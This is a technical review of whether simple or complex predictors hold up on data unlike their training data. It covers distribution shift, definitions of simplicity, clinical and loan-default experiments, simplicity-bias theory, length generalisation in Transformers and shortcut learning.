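# Simple and complex predictors on cases unlike their training data

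## What counts as a simple predictor, a new case and a robust result

A predictor is a rule that turns known facts about a case into an estimate of something unknown, such as a patient's risk of death or next week's number of flu cases. The rule can be as plain as "next week will be like this week" or as complex as a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. People apply predictors to cases outside the training data, and these often differ from the training cases. They may come from a later year, a different hospital or a heatwave hotter than any on record. Researchers disagree about whether simple predictors handle such changes better than complex ones. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from the words "simple", "new" and "robust". Each has several meanings, so the same experiment can support either side depending on which meaning its author picks.

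### Fitting, testing and shift

Suppose someone wants to predict how long the drive to work will take. Each past drive has inputs (the hour, the weather) and an outcome (the minutes it took). The predictor has adjustable numbers called parameters, and fitting means choosing values for them that bring its estimates close to the recorded outcomes. Scoring the predictor on those same drives is a poor test, because a rule that memorised them would score perfectly. The usual remedy is to set some cases aside at random before fitting and score the predictor on them. A predictor that does well on the fitting data but badly on these held-out cases has overfitted, which means its parameters reflect accidents of the sample.

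Held-out cases still come from the training distribution, the process that produced the data, so a score on them is an in-distribution score. This distribution is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, where $p(x)$ is how often each input $x$ occurs and $p(y \mid x)$ is how the outcome $y$ depends on $x$. Cases from a different process are out-of-distribution (OOD), and any difference between the two processes is a distribution shift. A table in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) sorts shifts by which of these two factors changes.

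In covariate shift, only $p(x)$ changes. For the driver, this could be a winter with more rain than usual, in which rain slows the traffic exactly as much as it always did. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. If the city closes a lane, the same hour in the same weather now means a longer drive. Concept shift can also come with a change of place. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of the soft drink called "soda", "pop" or "coke" in different regions. An analyst can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, for instance by fitting a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, but can detect concept shift only when new outcomes arrive. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) lists covariate shift among the shifts that allow correction at test time.

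Extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the region that the training data cover, such as half a metre of snow when the worst day on record had five centimetres. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) defines that region as the convex hull of the training points. With one input, the hull is the range from the lowest value to the highest; with two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. With more than about a hundred inputs, a new case almost never falls inside the hull unless the number of training cases grows exponentially with the number of inputs. By this definition nearly every prediction from an image is extrapolation, so the term no longer distinguishes unusual cases from ordinary ones. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied that most test cases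 do lie inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks (the numbers a network computes just before its answer), and that closeness to the training data is more closely related to accuracy than being inside the hull is. It is therefore more useful to define extrapolation by distance from the training data, which makes it a matter of degree.

Covariate shift and concept shift are also harder to distinguish far from the training data. If no training day had deep snow, there is no old relation between deep snow and driving time to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where old and new inputs do not overlap.

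Real records often change in several ways at once. In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) tracked predictors through six sources of medical data and could not guarantee that any of the simplifying assumptions held in any of them. In US lung-cancer records, one set of codes for the extent of the disease appeared in 1983, another had replaced it by 1988, and the second set was dropped in 2003. Accuracy jumped when each set was introduced, and many predictors lost accuracy when it was removed.

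### Five meanings of "simple"

The most visible kind of simplicity is having few inputs. A clinical score with three inputs cannot make an error by misusing a fourth. Another kind is having few parameters, as a straight line does with two. A third is having small weights (the parameters that multiply inputs), so that a change in an input changes the estimate only a little. A predictor can also be simple in having low effective complexity, which is how flexibly the fitted predictor can vary with its data, whatever its parameter count. Finally, it can have a short description length, which is the number of bits needed to specify it.

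These senses of "simple" often go together, and people switch between them without noticing, but a predictor can be simple in one sense and complex in another. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) gives a smooth formula with a single parameter that reproduces any dataset to any accuracy. The parameter is made by writing every data value in binary and joining the digits into one long number. The formula recovers the values by shifting that number along, one block of digits at a time. A thousand values at eight bits each need a parameter with about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula therefore has only one parameter, but its description is as long as the data, and it predicts nothing beyond them.

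A small predictor can be more complex than a large one if complexity means how much the training data can change its predictions. Suppose a lookup table holds 200 past patients and predicts a new patient's outcome by repeating that of the most similar old one. The table is small and has no weights. But for rules that average the outcomes of the $k$ nearest of $n$ past cases, *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) gives an effective number of parameters of $n/k$. The table uses $k=1$, so its effective number is 200, the maximum possible. Averaging 50 neighbours lowers the number to 4, and averaging all 200 lowers it to 1, because every patient then gets the same estimate. A network with a million weights can have a penalty so strict that its output is nearly a straight line in one input. Its effective complexity is then close to that of the line, so by this measure the network is simpler than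 the table.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a polynomial, $f(x)=\sum_j w_j x^j$, as an example of a large but constrained predictor. Fitting minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma>1$, which penalises the coefficients of higher powers more heavily. If the data lie on a straight line, the higher coefficients stay at zero; if the data curve, the fit uses as much curvature as it needs. Wilson compared a penalised 15th-order polynomial with an unpenalised one and with a plain quadratic on three problems. The penalised version did as well as or better than both at every training set size. Wilson therefore argues for flexible predictors with a soft preference for simplicity rather than hard limits, which may rule out real structure.

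In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026), of the Charité hospital in Berlin, argues for the hard limits, comparing a penalty to a leash and a restricted structure to a fence. A strong enough pattern in the training data can overcome a penalty, and the predictor then learns that pattern even if it held only at one hospital or in one year. Wilson's test points come from the same functions as the training points, while Lukas is worried about test cases that come from somewhere else, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to.

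### Why simplicity helps on unchanged data

The textbook case for simplicity rests on bias and variance. Imagine fitting the same kind of predictor many times, each time to a fresh sample from the training distribution, and looking at its estimates for one input. Then

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}.$$

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the truth. Variance is the scatter of the estimates from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no predictor could get right. A rigid predictor tends to have higher bias and lower variance than a flexible one. When data are few or noisy, the rigid predictor's lower variance outweighs its higher bias.

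Large neural networks seemed to break this rule. As *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, describes, they can fit their training data more closely than the old wisdom would allow and still predict very well in a number of settings. Wilson's answer is that parameter count was the wrong measure of simplicity all along, and that a bound using description length covers the networks too. For an error scored as right or wrong, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

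$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{K \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on the $n$ training cases, $R$ is the true error rate, and $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the predictor. In practice, the size of a compressed file is used in place of $K$. With 10,000 cases and $\delta = 0.05$, the true error rate of a 1,000-bit predictor can exceed its training error rate by at most 19 percentage points. For a 100-bit predictor, the limit is 6 points.

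All of this concerns cases from the training distribution. $R$ is an average over that distribution, and the inequality does not limit errors under any other. Bias is the distance from the truth at the tested inputs, so it also changes when the inputs or the truth change. For example, if the true curve is $y = x^2$ and the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line is $y = x - 1/6$, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. At $x = 3$, the line predicts 2.83 and a quadratic predictor gives 9. If the curve continues as before, the truth is 9 and the quadratic does much better. If the truth levels off at 1 beyond the training range, the quadratic is off by 8 and the line by only 1.83. The training data are identical in both cases, so they cannot determine which predictor will do better. They also cannot determine how well a simple rule will do if it relies on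 a shortcut, an input that predicts the outcome in training but not elsewhere.

### Three measures of robustness

Medical studies mostly score predictors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a predictor of death, AUROC is the probability that it assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

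The most direct measure of robustness is a predictor's score on the new cases. Many authors instead report how far the score drops from the old cases to the new ones. A drop is a useful warning that something has changed, but it is a poor way to choose between predictors, because a worthless predictor can have no drop at all. For example, a rule that gives every patient the same risk scores 0.5 in every year and every hospital.

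Effective robustness is how far a model's out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy exceeds the level predicted from its in-distribution accuracy. That prediction must be based on other models. In image recognition, it can often be read from a straight line, because models' accuracies on old and new images tend to fall close to one. Suppose models with 80% accuracy on old images typically get 65% on new ones, and models with 90% typically get 75%. A model that scores 80% on old images and 70% on new ones has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points. A model that scores 90% and 75% has none, but it is still the better model to use on the new images because it classifies more of them correctly.

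### Deaths in intensive care

Lukas's own experiment shows how much depends on the choice. The task was to predict which intensive-care patients die in hospital, using MIMIC-IV, a database of anonymised records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Lukas fitted two predictors to stays from 2008–2014 and applied them unchanged to stays from 2015–2016, when the hospital switched to a new system of diagnosis codes, and from 2017–2019. The three periods included 68,546 stays in total. The simple predictor was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. It used nine inputs, including age, heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. The complex predictor was a neural network with a penalty on large weights, and it used every available numeric input.

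| AUROC | 2008–2014 (fitting period) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, nine inputs | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

Lukas counts this case as a win for the logistic regression, because its score rose by 0.006 overall while the network's fell by 0.194. Yet the network has the higher score in every column, so a hospital choosing between the two in 2015 would have ranked its patients better with the network. Effective robustness can't be used to decide which model did better, because it is measured against a trend across models, and two models are too few to establish one.

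The 0.954 also probably comes from the same stays that Lukas used for fitting. Lukas calls it "training AUROC" and explains the term as performance on the training distribution, which could mean held-out patients from 2008–2014, but the methods describe no held-out patients from those years. If so, the fall to 0.740 combines the effect of the shift with ordinary overfitting, which would lower the score even on new patients from the same years. A logistic regression with nine inputs has little room to overfit tens of thousands of stays, so comparing the two models' drops would be biased against the network. Benchmarks routinely avoid this problem. For its MIMIC mortality task, *Wild-Time* (2022) calculates the pre-shift score on a held-out 20% of the cases from each training period.

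Two studies of the same database did hold patients out, and neither found a collapse. Zhou and colleagues saw fairly stable scores over the years. Logistic regression scored higher than both a neural network and gradient boosting (a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting the ones before) at the start, and was still ahead later. Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026), in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, fitted predictors to stays from 2008–2016. Their logistic regression scored 0.870 on held-out patients from those years, 0.888 in 2017–2019 and 0.887 in 2020–2022. Gradient boosting scored 0.890, 0.909 and 0.903 over the same periods. The set-ups differ from Lukas's. Uddin and colleagues kept only patients still in intensive care after 48 hours, and their training years include the change of codes. Even so, it looks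 likely that most of the network's 0.194 was overfitting.

Their study also casts doubt on the simple predictor in Lukas's comparison. One of the predictor's nine inputs is the length of the intensive-care stay, which isn't known until the patient leaves. Uddin and colleagues had made the same mistake in an earlier version of their model. When they removed that input, the score fell by about 0.02, though they changed something else at the same time.

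Scores fell far more with a change of hospital than with the passage of time. When Uddin and colleagues applied their Boston predictors to 54,696 stays in 205 other US hospitals, logistic regression fell to 0.729 and gradient boosting to 0.819. The complex predictor, gradient boosting, had both the higher score in the new hospitals and the smaller drop.

The other datasets of Zhou and colleagues better support Lukas's general idea. For survival in colon and lung cancer, boosted trees and neural networks beat logistic regression until the training data were about four years old, then fell behind it. For deaths in national COVID-19 records, the same reversal came after seven months. But for breast cancer and for patients waiting for a liver transplant, boosted trees stayed ahead over the whole period.

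### Loans, and a survey of fifteen domains

Lukas's second experiment is more convincing than the first. Lukas fitted a range of predictors of loan default to 75,088 loans made in 2011–2012 through LendingClub, an American lending platform, and tested them on later loans, including 668,651 from 2015–2016. A transformer (a type of large neural network) adapted for tabular data had the best training score, 0.720, but fell by 0.039 to 0.681 in the last period. Gradient boosting fell by 0.020. A logistic regression with eight inputs rose by 0.020, and since its lowest score in any period was 0.674, it must have finished at about 0.694 or higher. The simple predictor therefore scores higher than the transformer in the last period, by a small margin of about a hundredth, and this holds even if the 0.720 has the same flaw as the 0.954.

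Lukas uses cases like these to build a rule for when to prefer a simple predictor. The rule scores a domain on five indicators: relationships that change over time, predictors that fail to transfer between institutions, data that are scarce relative to the problem's complexity, a recorded outcome that is only a rough proxy, and weak causal knowledge. A score of three or more favours a simple predictor, and a score of one or zero favours a complex one. Lukas applied the rule to 15 domains from the published literature, and its choice matched the winner in 13 (87%, 95% confidence interval 62% to 96%). In the other two, income prediction and psychiatric deterioration, the rule favoured a simple predictor but the complex one won.

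Lukas presents the survey as exploratory and says that the domains were chosen to cover the range rather than as a representative sample. The way the survey counts agreements weakens it further. Five of the 13 are fields such as protein structure, board games and machine translation, which Lukas includes as anchors but which are not strict tests of shift. In the unstable domains, a simple model wins if it degrades less, "even if the complex model achieved higher absolute OOD accuracy". Intensive care therefore counted as a win for the simple model although the network scored 0.024 higher, while in psychiatry a lead of 0.02 counted as a win for the complex model. Recidivism, where both models scored 0.65, also counted as a win for the simple one.

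The sepsis entry has a different fault. It compares a simple bedside score (0.74) with a warning system from the software company Epic (0.63), which Lukas classes as a complex model. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version of Epic's system was a penalised logistic regression. Its successor uses gradient boosting and beat the old version at all four health systems in their study, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. The improvement may not be due entirely to complexity, because Epic had also repaired other weaknesses and each site had tuned the new version on its own past patients. Without intensive care, recidivism and sepsis, five of the eight cases where the survey found that the simpler model won remain: hospital readmission, loan default, stock returns, gene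 expression in cancer and macroeconomic forecasting.

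## Combinations never seen in training: when the simplest rule is the right one

Training data restrict a predictor on cases like those in the data and leave it free everywhere else. Take a predictor whose inputs are each coded +1 or −1, and suppose that one input, $x_1$, equals +1 in every training case. If $f$ fits the data perfectly, then so does

$$f(x) + (1 - x_1)\,\Delta(x)$$

for any function $\Delta$, because the added term is zero whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = -1$, the added term is $2\Delta(x)$, which can be anything. All these predictors have the same training error and the same score on held-out cases from the training distribution, so more data of the same kind can't decide between them. Yet fitting always ends with one of them. Something other than the data must make the choice, such as the form of the predictor, a penalty or the way the fitting procedure searches.

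The traditional advice, Occam's razor, is to choose the simpler rule. *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), a survey of methods that learn rules in the form of logic programs, distinguishes two versions. The first is to choose the simpler of two rules that predict equally well, because simplicity is desirable in itself. The second is to choose the simpler of two rules that fit the training data equally well, because it is likely to predict better. Only the second depends on an empirical claim, and one way to test that claim is to use cases that combine familiar features that never occurred together in training.

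### Four kinds of circle

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, ran such a test with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Each picture showed a circle in one of two colours and one of two sizes, on one of two background shades, which makes eight classes. They trained the model on 50,000 images from each of four classes: a large blue circle on the first background, and the three classes that differ from it in one attribute. The training set had no images from the other four classes, which differ from it in two or three attributes. When given their labels, the model drew all four correctly.

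To study the reason, Ge and colleagues replaced the images with points in three-dimensional space. Each class became a corner of a cube with sides of length 1, with the large blue circle on the first background at (0,0,0). A small network with 128 hidden units had to learn the identity map, which returns the three numbers it receives. It trained on 400 points, 100 scattered around each of the four training corners. Averaged over ten networks, the mean squared error was 0.0006 on the training points and between 0.004 and 0.016 around the four new corners, or 6 to 26 times larger. Even the largest of these errors means that the network missed by about an eighth of the cube's side in each coordinate.

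They then trained rival networks to be right near the old corners and wrong near the new ones. Each rival's training set had 400 correct points from the old corners and 400 points from the new corners with altered answers. In 80 settings, the altered answers moved each new corner to a random location, and in another 20 they moved it to a randomly chosen corner. One setting reversed every coordinate, so that 0 became 1 and 1 became 0. Ten more blended this reversal with the identity in steps of 10%, starting from no reversal. Ge and colleagues trained ten networks per setting, 1,110 in total, and measured complexity by the sum of the squared weights and biases. The rivals consistently had larger sums than networks trained on the 400 correct points alone.

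The likely explanation is geometric. Four points that do not lie in one plane determine a linear rule in three inputs, so the identity is the only linear rule that fits the training data. Any other rule that fits must bend somewhere between the training corners and the new ones. In a network of this kind, a bend requires hidden units that switch on or off along the way, and these units need their own weights.

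### What the theorem assumes

Ge and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about covariate shift. Let $\beta$ be the parameters of a predictor, $\mathcal{B}_S$ the set of all parameter values that predict best on the training distribution, and $R(\beta)$ a measure of complexity, such as the sum of squared weights. The central assumption is that the true parameter $\beta^\star$, the only one that also predicts best on the new cases, is the simplest member of that set:

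$$\beta^\star = \arg\min_{\beta \in \mathcal{B}_S} R(\beta).$$

The theorem is about the predictor that minimises $\ell_n(\beta) + \lambda R(\beta)$, where $\ell_n$ is the average loss (a measure of misfit) on $n$ training cases and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty $R(\beta)$.

In the constant-gap regime, every rival in $\mathcal{B}_S$ is more complex than the truth by at least a fixed amount $\Delta$. The theorem sets $\lambda = (8B_0/\Delta)\sqrt{\log n / n}$, where $B_0\sqrt{\log n/n}$ is the most by which chance can move the average loss of any one predictor. Chance can therefore lower a rival's average loss relative to the truth's by at most $2B_0\sqrt{\log n/n}$, while the rival's penalty exceeds the truth's by at least $\lambda\Delta = 8B_0\sqrt{\log n/n}$, so the truth has a lower penalized loss than any rival. Because $\lambda$ shrinks as data accumulate, the penalty also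 distorts the estimate less. The excess loss on the new cases falls in proportion to $1/n$, apart from logarithmic factors. One part of the bound is proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, so that part quadruples if the gap halves.

In the vanishing-gap regime, some rivals are almost as simple as the truth, as happens when the perfect fits form a continuous surface. The theorem then requires that any perfect fit $\beta_0$ of nearly minimal complexity also lies close to the truth:

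$$\|\beta_0 - \beta^\star\| \le \big(R(\beta_0) - R(\beta^\star)\big)^{\tau}, \qquad \tau \ge 9.$$

This condition is strict. With $\tau = 9$, a rival whose complexity exceeds the truth's by 0.5 may be at most 0.002 away from the truth. Under this condition, the excess loss falls in proportion to $n^{-(1 - 2/(3\tau))}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors. With $\tau = 9$, ten times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of 8.4 instead of 10.

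The theorem shows how to find the truth if the truth is the simplest perfect fit, but it gives no reason to think it is. The evidence for that has to come from the cube experiment. The rivals in that experiment had to fit twice as many points, in twice as many places, which could enlarge their weights even if the extra answers were correct. The right control is a network trained on 800 correct points. Ge and colleagues trained such networks, since the first step of their blend contains no reversal, but they group them with the rivals and don't discuss them as a control. A sample of 110 altered maps also doesn't show that the identity has the smallest weights of all perfect fits.

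The theorem also does not quite apply to the networks in the experiment. It concerns fitting with a penalty, but the training recipe for the cube networks lists none, so their success probably reflects the simplicity bias of ordinary training. Moreover, the simplest fit is never unique, because swapping two hidden units changes $\beta$ but not the predictions or the sum of squared weights. Ge and colleagues notice the same problem in a smaller example and expect that treating equivalent parameters as one in the theorem would solve it.

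### Simple and complex parts of one predictor

A single predictor can also have a simple part and a complex part, and a shift may affect the inputs of one more than those of the other. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, analysed outcomes of the form $f(u) + g(v)$ plus noise, where $f$ belongs to a smaller family of functions than $g$. They measure a shift by the largest factor by which any set of inputs becomes more common. Write $\nu_{uv}$ for this factor when $u$ and $v$ are taken together, and $\nu_v$ for the factor when $v$ is taken alone. If $E$ is the predictor's squared error on the training distribution, beyond the noise, the standard bound on its error after the shift is $\nu_{uv}E$. Simchowitz and colleagues start instead from

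$$E_{\text{new}} \le 2\,(\nu_{uv} E_f + \nu_v E),$$

where $E_f$ is the part of the error that comes from $f$ and that $g$ cannot compensate for. They prove that fitting recovers the simple part faster than the complex one, so $E_f$ tends to be much smaller than $E$, and the large factor multiplies a small error. For example, with $\nu_{uv} = 50$, $\nu_v = 2$, $E = 0.1$ and $E_f = 0.005$, the standard bound is 5 and the new one is 0.9.

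For combinations that never occurred in training, $\nu_{uv}$ is infinite and both bounds are useless. If $f$ is linear, however, Simchowitz and colleagues can replace $\nu_{uv}$ with a ratio that can stay finite even for new combinations. The ratio is how widely $u$ varies around its usual value for a given $v$ in the new data, divided by the same quantity in the old data. This fits the cube experiment, where a linear rule extended to corners with no data.

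Their experiments suggest the same. They call one feature simpler than another if networks make smaller errors on a comparable task involving it, on unshifted data. A network trained on 1,000 expert demonstrations to control a simulated robot arm performed better with a wider range of masses for the pushed object (the simpler feature) than with a wider range of damping in the arm's joints. In bird photographs, accuracy fell less when the mix of land and water backgrounds changed than when the mix of bird types did. These comparisons are only suggestive, because equal changes in two proportions or two spreads need not be equally severe shifts. The bound holds only under covariate shift.

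### When the attributes interact

The circles were an easy case because each attribute affects the picture independently of the others. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) studied targets without this property. Any rule with ±1 inputs can be written as a sum of products of inputs, and its degree is the largest number of inputs in one product. One of the paper's targets was $x_1x_2$, which is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ (the "exclusive or" of logic). Training covered every combination except those with $x_1 = x_2 = -1$.

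| Inputs | Target $x_1x_2$ | Lower-degree rule $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both are +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Only $x_2$ is −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Only $x_1$ is −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both are −1 (never in training) | +1 | −3 |

The rule $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ fits the training data perfectly and has degree 1, while the target has degree 2. Abbe and colleagues trained a Transformer on inputs with 15 entries, 13 of them irrelevant to the target. It learned almost exactly the degree-1 rule and was therefore wrong on the missing combination.

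For two attributes, this design is the same as in the circle experiment. The training data contain a standard case and each single change, and the test case has both changes. In both experiments, training ended close to the rule that adds up the separate effects. That rule was right for the circles, whose attributes do not interact, and wrong for $x_1x_2$, which is entirely an interaction. Whether effects add up depends on the subject matter, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two situations. Researchers face the same question when they predict what happens when two genes in a cell are changed at once.

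Abbe and colleagues also prove that some simpler models learn the lowest-degree rule. One is the random features model, a network in which only the last layer learns. To express a product of $k$ of its $d$ inputs, this model needs squared weights that grow at least in proportion to $d^k$. The fit with the smallest weights therefore avoids high-degree terms whenever low-degree terms can fit the data. This links small weights, the measure that Ge and colleagues use, to low degree. The tendency toward low degree was weaker in ordinary networks without the Transformer's attention mechanism (which lets each position in a sequence draw on the others) and at very large learning rates.

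### Inputs longer than any in training

Degree is only one measure of simplicity, and on some tasks it predicts the wrong behaviour. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) propose program length instead. They measure it in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a Transformer. They conjecture that a well-trained Transformer will probably handle inputs longer than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it.

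Researchers tested transformers on seven tasks. Four have short programs: counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying a sequence with no repeated symbols. On all four, the transformers succeeded on inputs longer than those in training. Those trained to copy up to 40 symbols copied 50 perfectly. The researchers found no short program for addition, for parity (whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s) or for copying with repeated symbols, and the transformers failed on longer inputs for these tasks. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance once inputs were five symbols longer than in training.

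Seven tasks is a small sample, and a researcher who knows the results may search harder for a short program where one is needed. Stronger evidence comes from cases where Zhou, Bradley and colleagues changed a task's format to change its program. For parity, they had the network write down a running answer after each 1, which turns a long calculation into many short steps. All networks trained on lengths up to 40 then solved length 50 perfectly. But writing intermediate steps does not help by itself. For finding the most frequent symbol, they designed steps that look natural to people but need a longer program, and performance on longer inputs got worse.

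They also compared program length with degree directly. The task was to report whether 20 bits are all 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1, and any 0 was among the first 15. In testing, any 0 was among the last five. The lowest-degree rule ignores bits that never changed in training, so it misses every 0 in the test. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) proves a general version: the lowest-degree fit never uses positions that stayed fixed in training, so it fails whenever the true rule depends on them. In the 20-bit task, however, the shortest RASP-L program is a single line that searches the whole input for a 0, and the trained Transformer scored 100%. A plain network without attention did not generalise in this way. The same data therefore led to different rules in different architectures, so which rule is simplest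 depends on the learner.

Changing the architecture can also make a difficult task simple. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) shows that copying, parity and addition can be solved by repeating one short RASP-L program as many times as the input requires. Transformers that repeat the same layers in this way did better on longer inputs than the standard designs in the comparison. However, *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) casts doubt on whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, on the grounds that a large, randomly initialised network would mix many computations chaotically before finding the useful one.

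More recent theoretical work studies how long the training inputs must be to rule out every wrong program. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a guarantee for a class of programs related to RASP. If a program has $K$ attention components and whole-number settings of size up to $T$, a length of about $T$ raised to a multiple of $K$ is enough. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) shows that for a related class the necessary length can be exponential in program size. For instance, a program that accepts only a string of exactly one million a's needs about 20 bits to store that number. It behaves like a program that accepts nothing on every shorter string, so training on shorter strings cannot rule out either program.

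*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that even these guarantees assume an idealised learner that fits the data perfectly and favours simple models. So far, the evidence on whether ordinary training behaves like that learner comes from experiments like those above.

### Simple in which language?

Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, objects to the whole approach because simplicity depends on how a rule is written down, whereas success on new cases depends on what the rule does. Bennett treats a rule as a set of basic statements from some vocabulary and measures its complexity by the number of statements it needs. If the vocabulary contains every possible statement, any rule can be written as one statement, and all rules are equally simple. Differences in simplicity therefore come from the choice of vocabulary. In the table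 above, for example, $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is simpler than $x_1x_2$ in a language of sums, but $x_1x_2$ is simpler in a language with a single word for "the inputs agree". A learner using that second language would get the missing combination right.

Bennett proposes choosing the weakest rule that gives correct answers, the one that excludes the fewest possibilities. "The key is metal" is weaker than "the key is brass", although the two sentences are equally long. Bennett proves that this choice gives the best chance of generalising if all tasks are equally likely. Real tasks probably do not meet that condition, since people mostly want predictors for a small and regular subset of all conceivable tasks. In experiments from an earlier paper, *The optimal choice of hypothesis is the weakest, not the shortest* (2023), weak rules generalised at a rate 110–500% higher than short ones, though the percentages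 alone do not show how often either kind succeeded. Weakness also depends on the vocabulary, because Bennett measures it by counting the statements in the chosen language that are compatible with the rule.

When rules are compared by description length, the choice of programming language can determine which rule is preferred for unseen combinations, however much training data there is. Two rules that agree on all possible training inputs will always fit the data equally well, so the shorter one is preferred, and changing the language can change which one is shorter. A common defence of description length is that general-purpose languages can translate one another. Changing the language therefore changes any program's length by at most the length of a translator, and enough data will outweigh that constant. This defence holds only for cases from the training distribution, where a wrong rule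 eventually fits the data worse.

A better reply is to measure simplicity in the learner's own language. RASP-L describes what is easy for a Transformer, and on the 20-bit task it correctly predicted what the trained network would do with inputs unlike its training data. Simplicity can therefore help predict a network's behaviour, but that behaviour is correct only if the true rule is also simple in the network's language. Bennett offers a reason why it often is. A system with a limited vocabulary works efficiently only if it has short expressions for constraints useful across many tasks, and processes such as natural selection favour such systems.

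## Coloured digits and birds on the wrong background: when the simplest rule is a shortcut

The networks in the circle experiment learned the simplest rule that fitted their data, and that rule was also the true one. Many training sets contain a pattern that is simpler than the true rule but fails on other data. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network trained on photographs of cows, mostly in green pastures, and camels, mostly in deserts. The network can score well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Background colour is a shortcut that is easier to detect than an animal's shape. To study such failures, researchers build datasets that contain a shortcut of known strength, then deliberately break the link between the shortcut and the label.

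### Two standard test beds

Arjovsky and colleagues built a coloured dataset from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in which the task is to separate low digits (0–4) from high ones (5–9). They reversed a random 25% of the labels, so that even a model that identified every digit correctly would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in another, but in only 10% of the test images. A small network with standard training scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far worse than guessing. The same kind of network trained on grey images scored 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set.

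This is concept shift, because a green 3 has the label "low" more than nine times in ten in training but only one time in four in the test. Colour was both simpler than shape and more accurate in training, so a learner with no preference for simple rules would have used it too. The experiment therefore does not show that such a preference misled the network.

The other test bed is Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The label depends on the bird alone, so a new mix of backgrounds is covariate shift. A large image network classified every training image correctly. It also got 97.3% of test images right when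 the combinations of bird and background had the same proportions as in training, but only 60.0% right on its worst combination. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. The corresponding figures were 94.8% and 41.1%.

Making the network simpler did not solve the problem by itself. A much stronger penalty on large weights cut accuracy in the worst Waterbirds group from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer fit every training image, and the rare ones contributed too little to the average loss to be worth fitting. Sagawa and colleagues then trained the network to minimise the loss in whichever group was doing worst, instead of the average loss. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 76.9% with the ordinary penalty and 84.6% with the stronger one. The stronger penalty therefore helped only when training gave enough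 weight to the rare cases, which required someone to record the background of every training image.

### Two features that work equally well

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) separated simplicity from accuracy in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* by making datasets in which several features predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. They measured complexity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. A linear feature needs one piece, a single cut-off with one class above it and the other below. A "five-slab" feature needs four, because the classes alternate in five bands.

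After training, Shah and colleagues shuffled some of the features among the test cases to find out which ones the networks used. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the linear feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the complex features, even when there were 249 of them and only one linear feature. Networks trained on the same amount of data without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex features.

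An image version gave the same result. Each picture joined an MNIST digit to a small CIFAR-10 photograph. One class paired zeros with cars, and the other paired ones with trucks. Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy without using the photographs. When trained on the photographs alone, one of these networks told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy.

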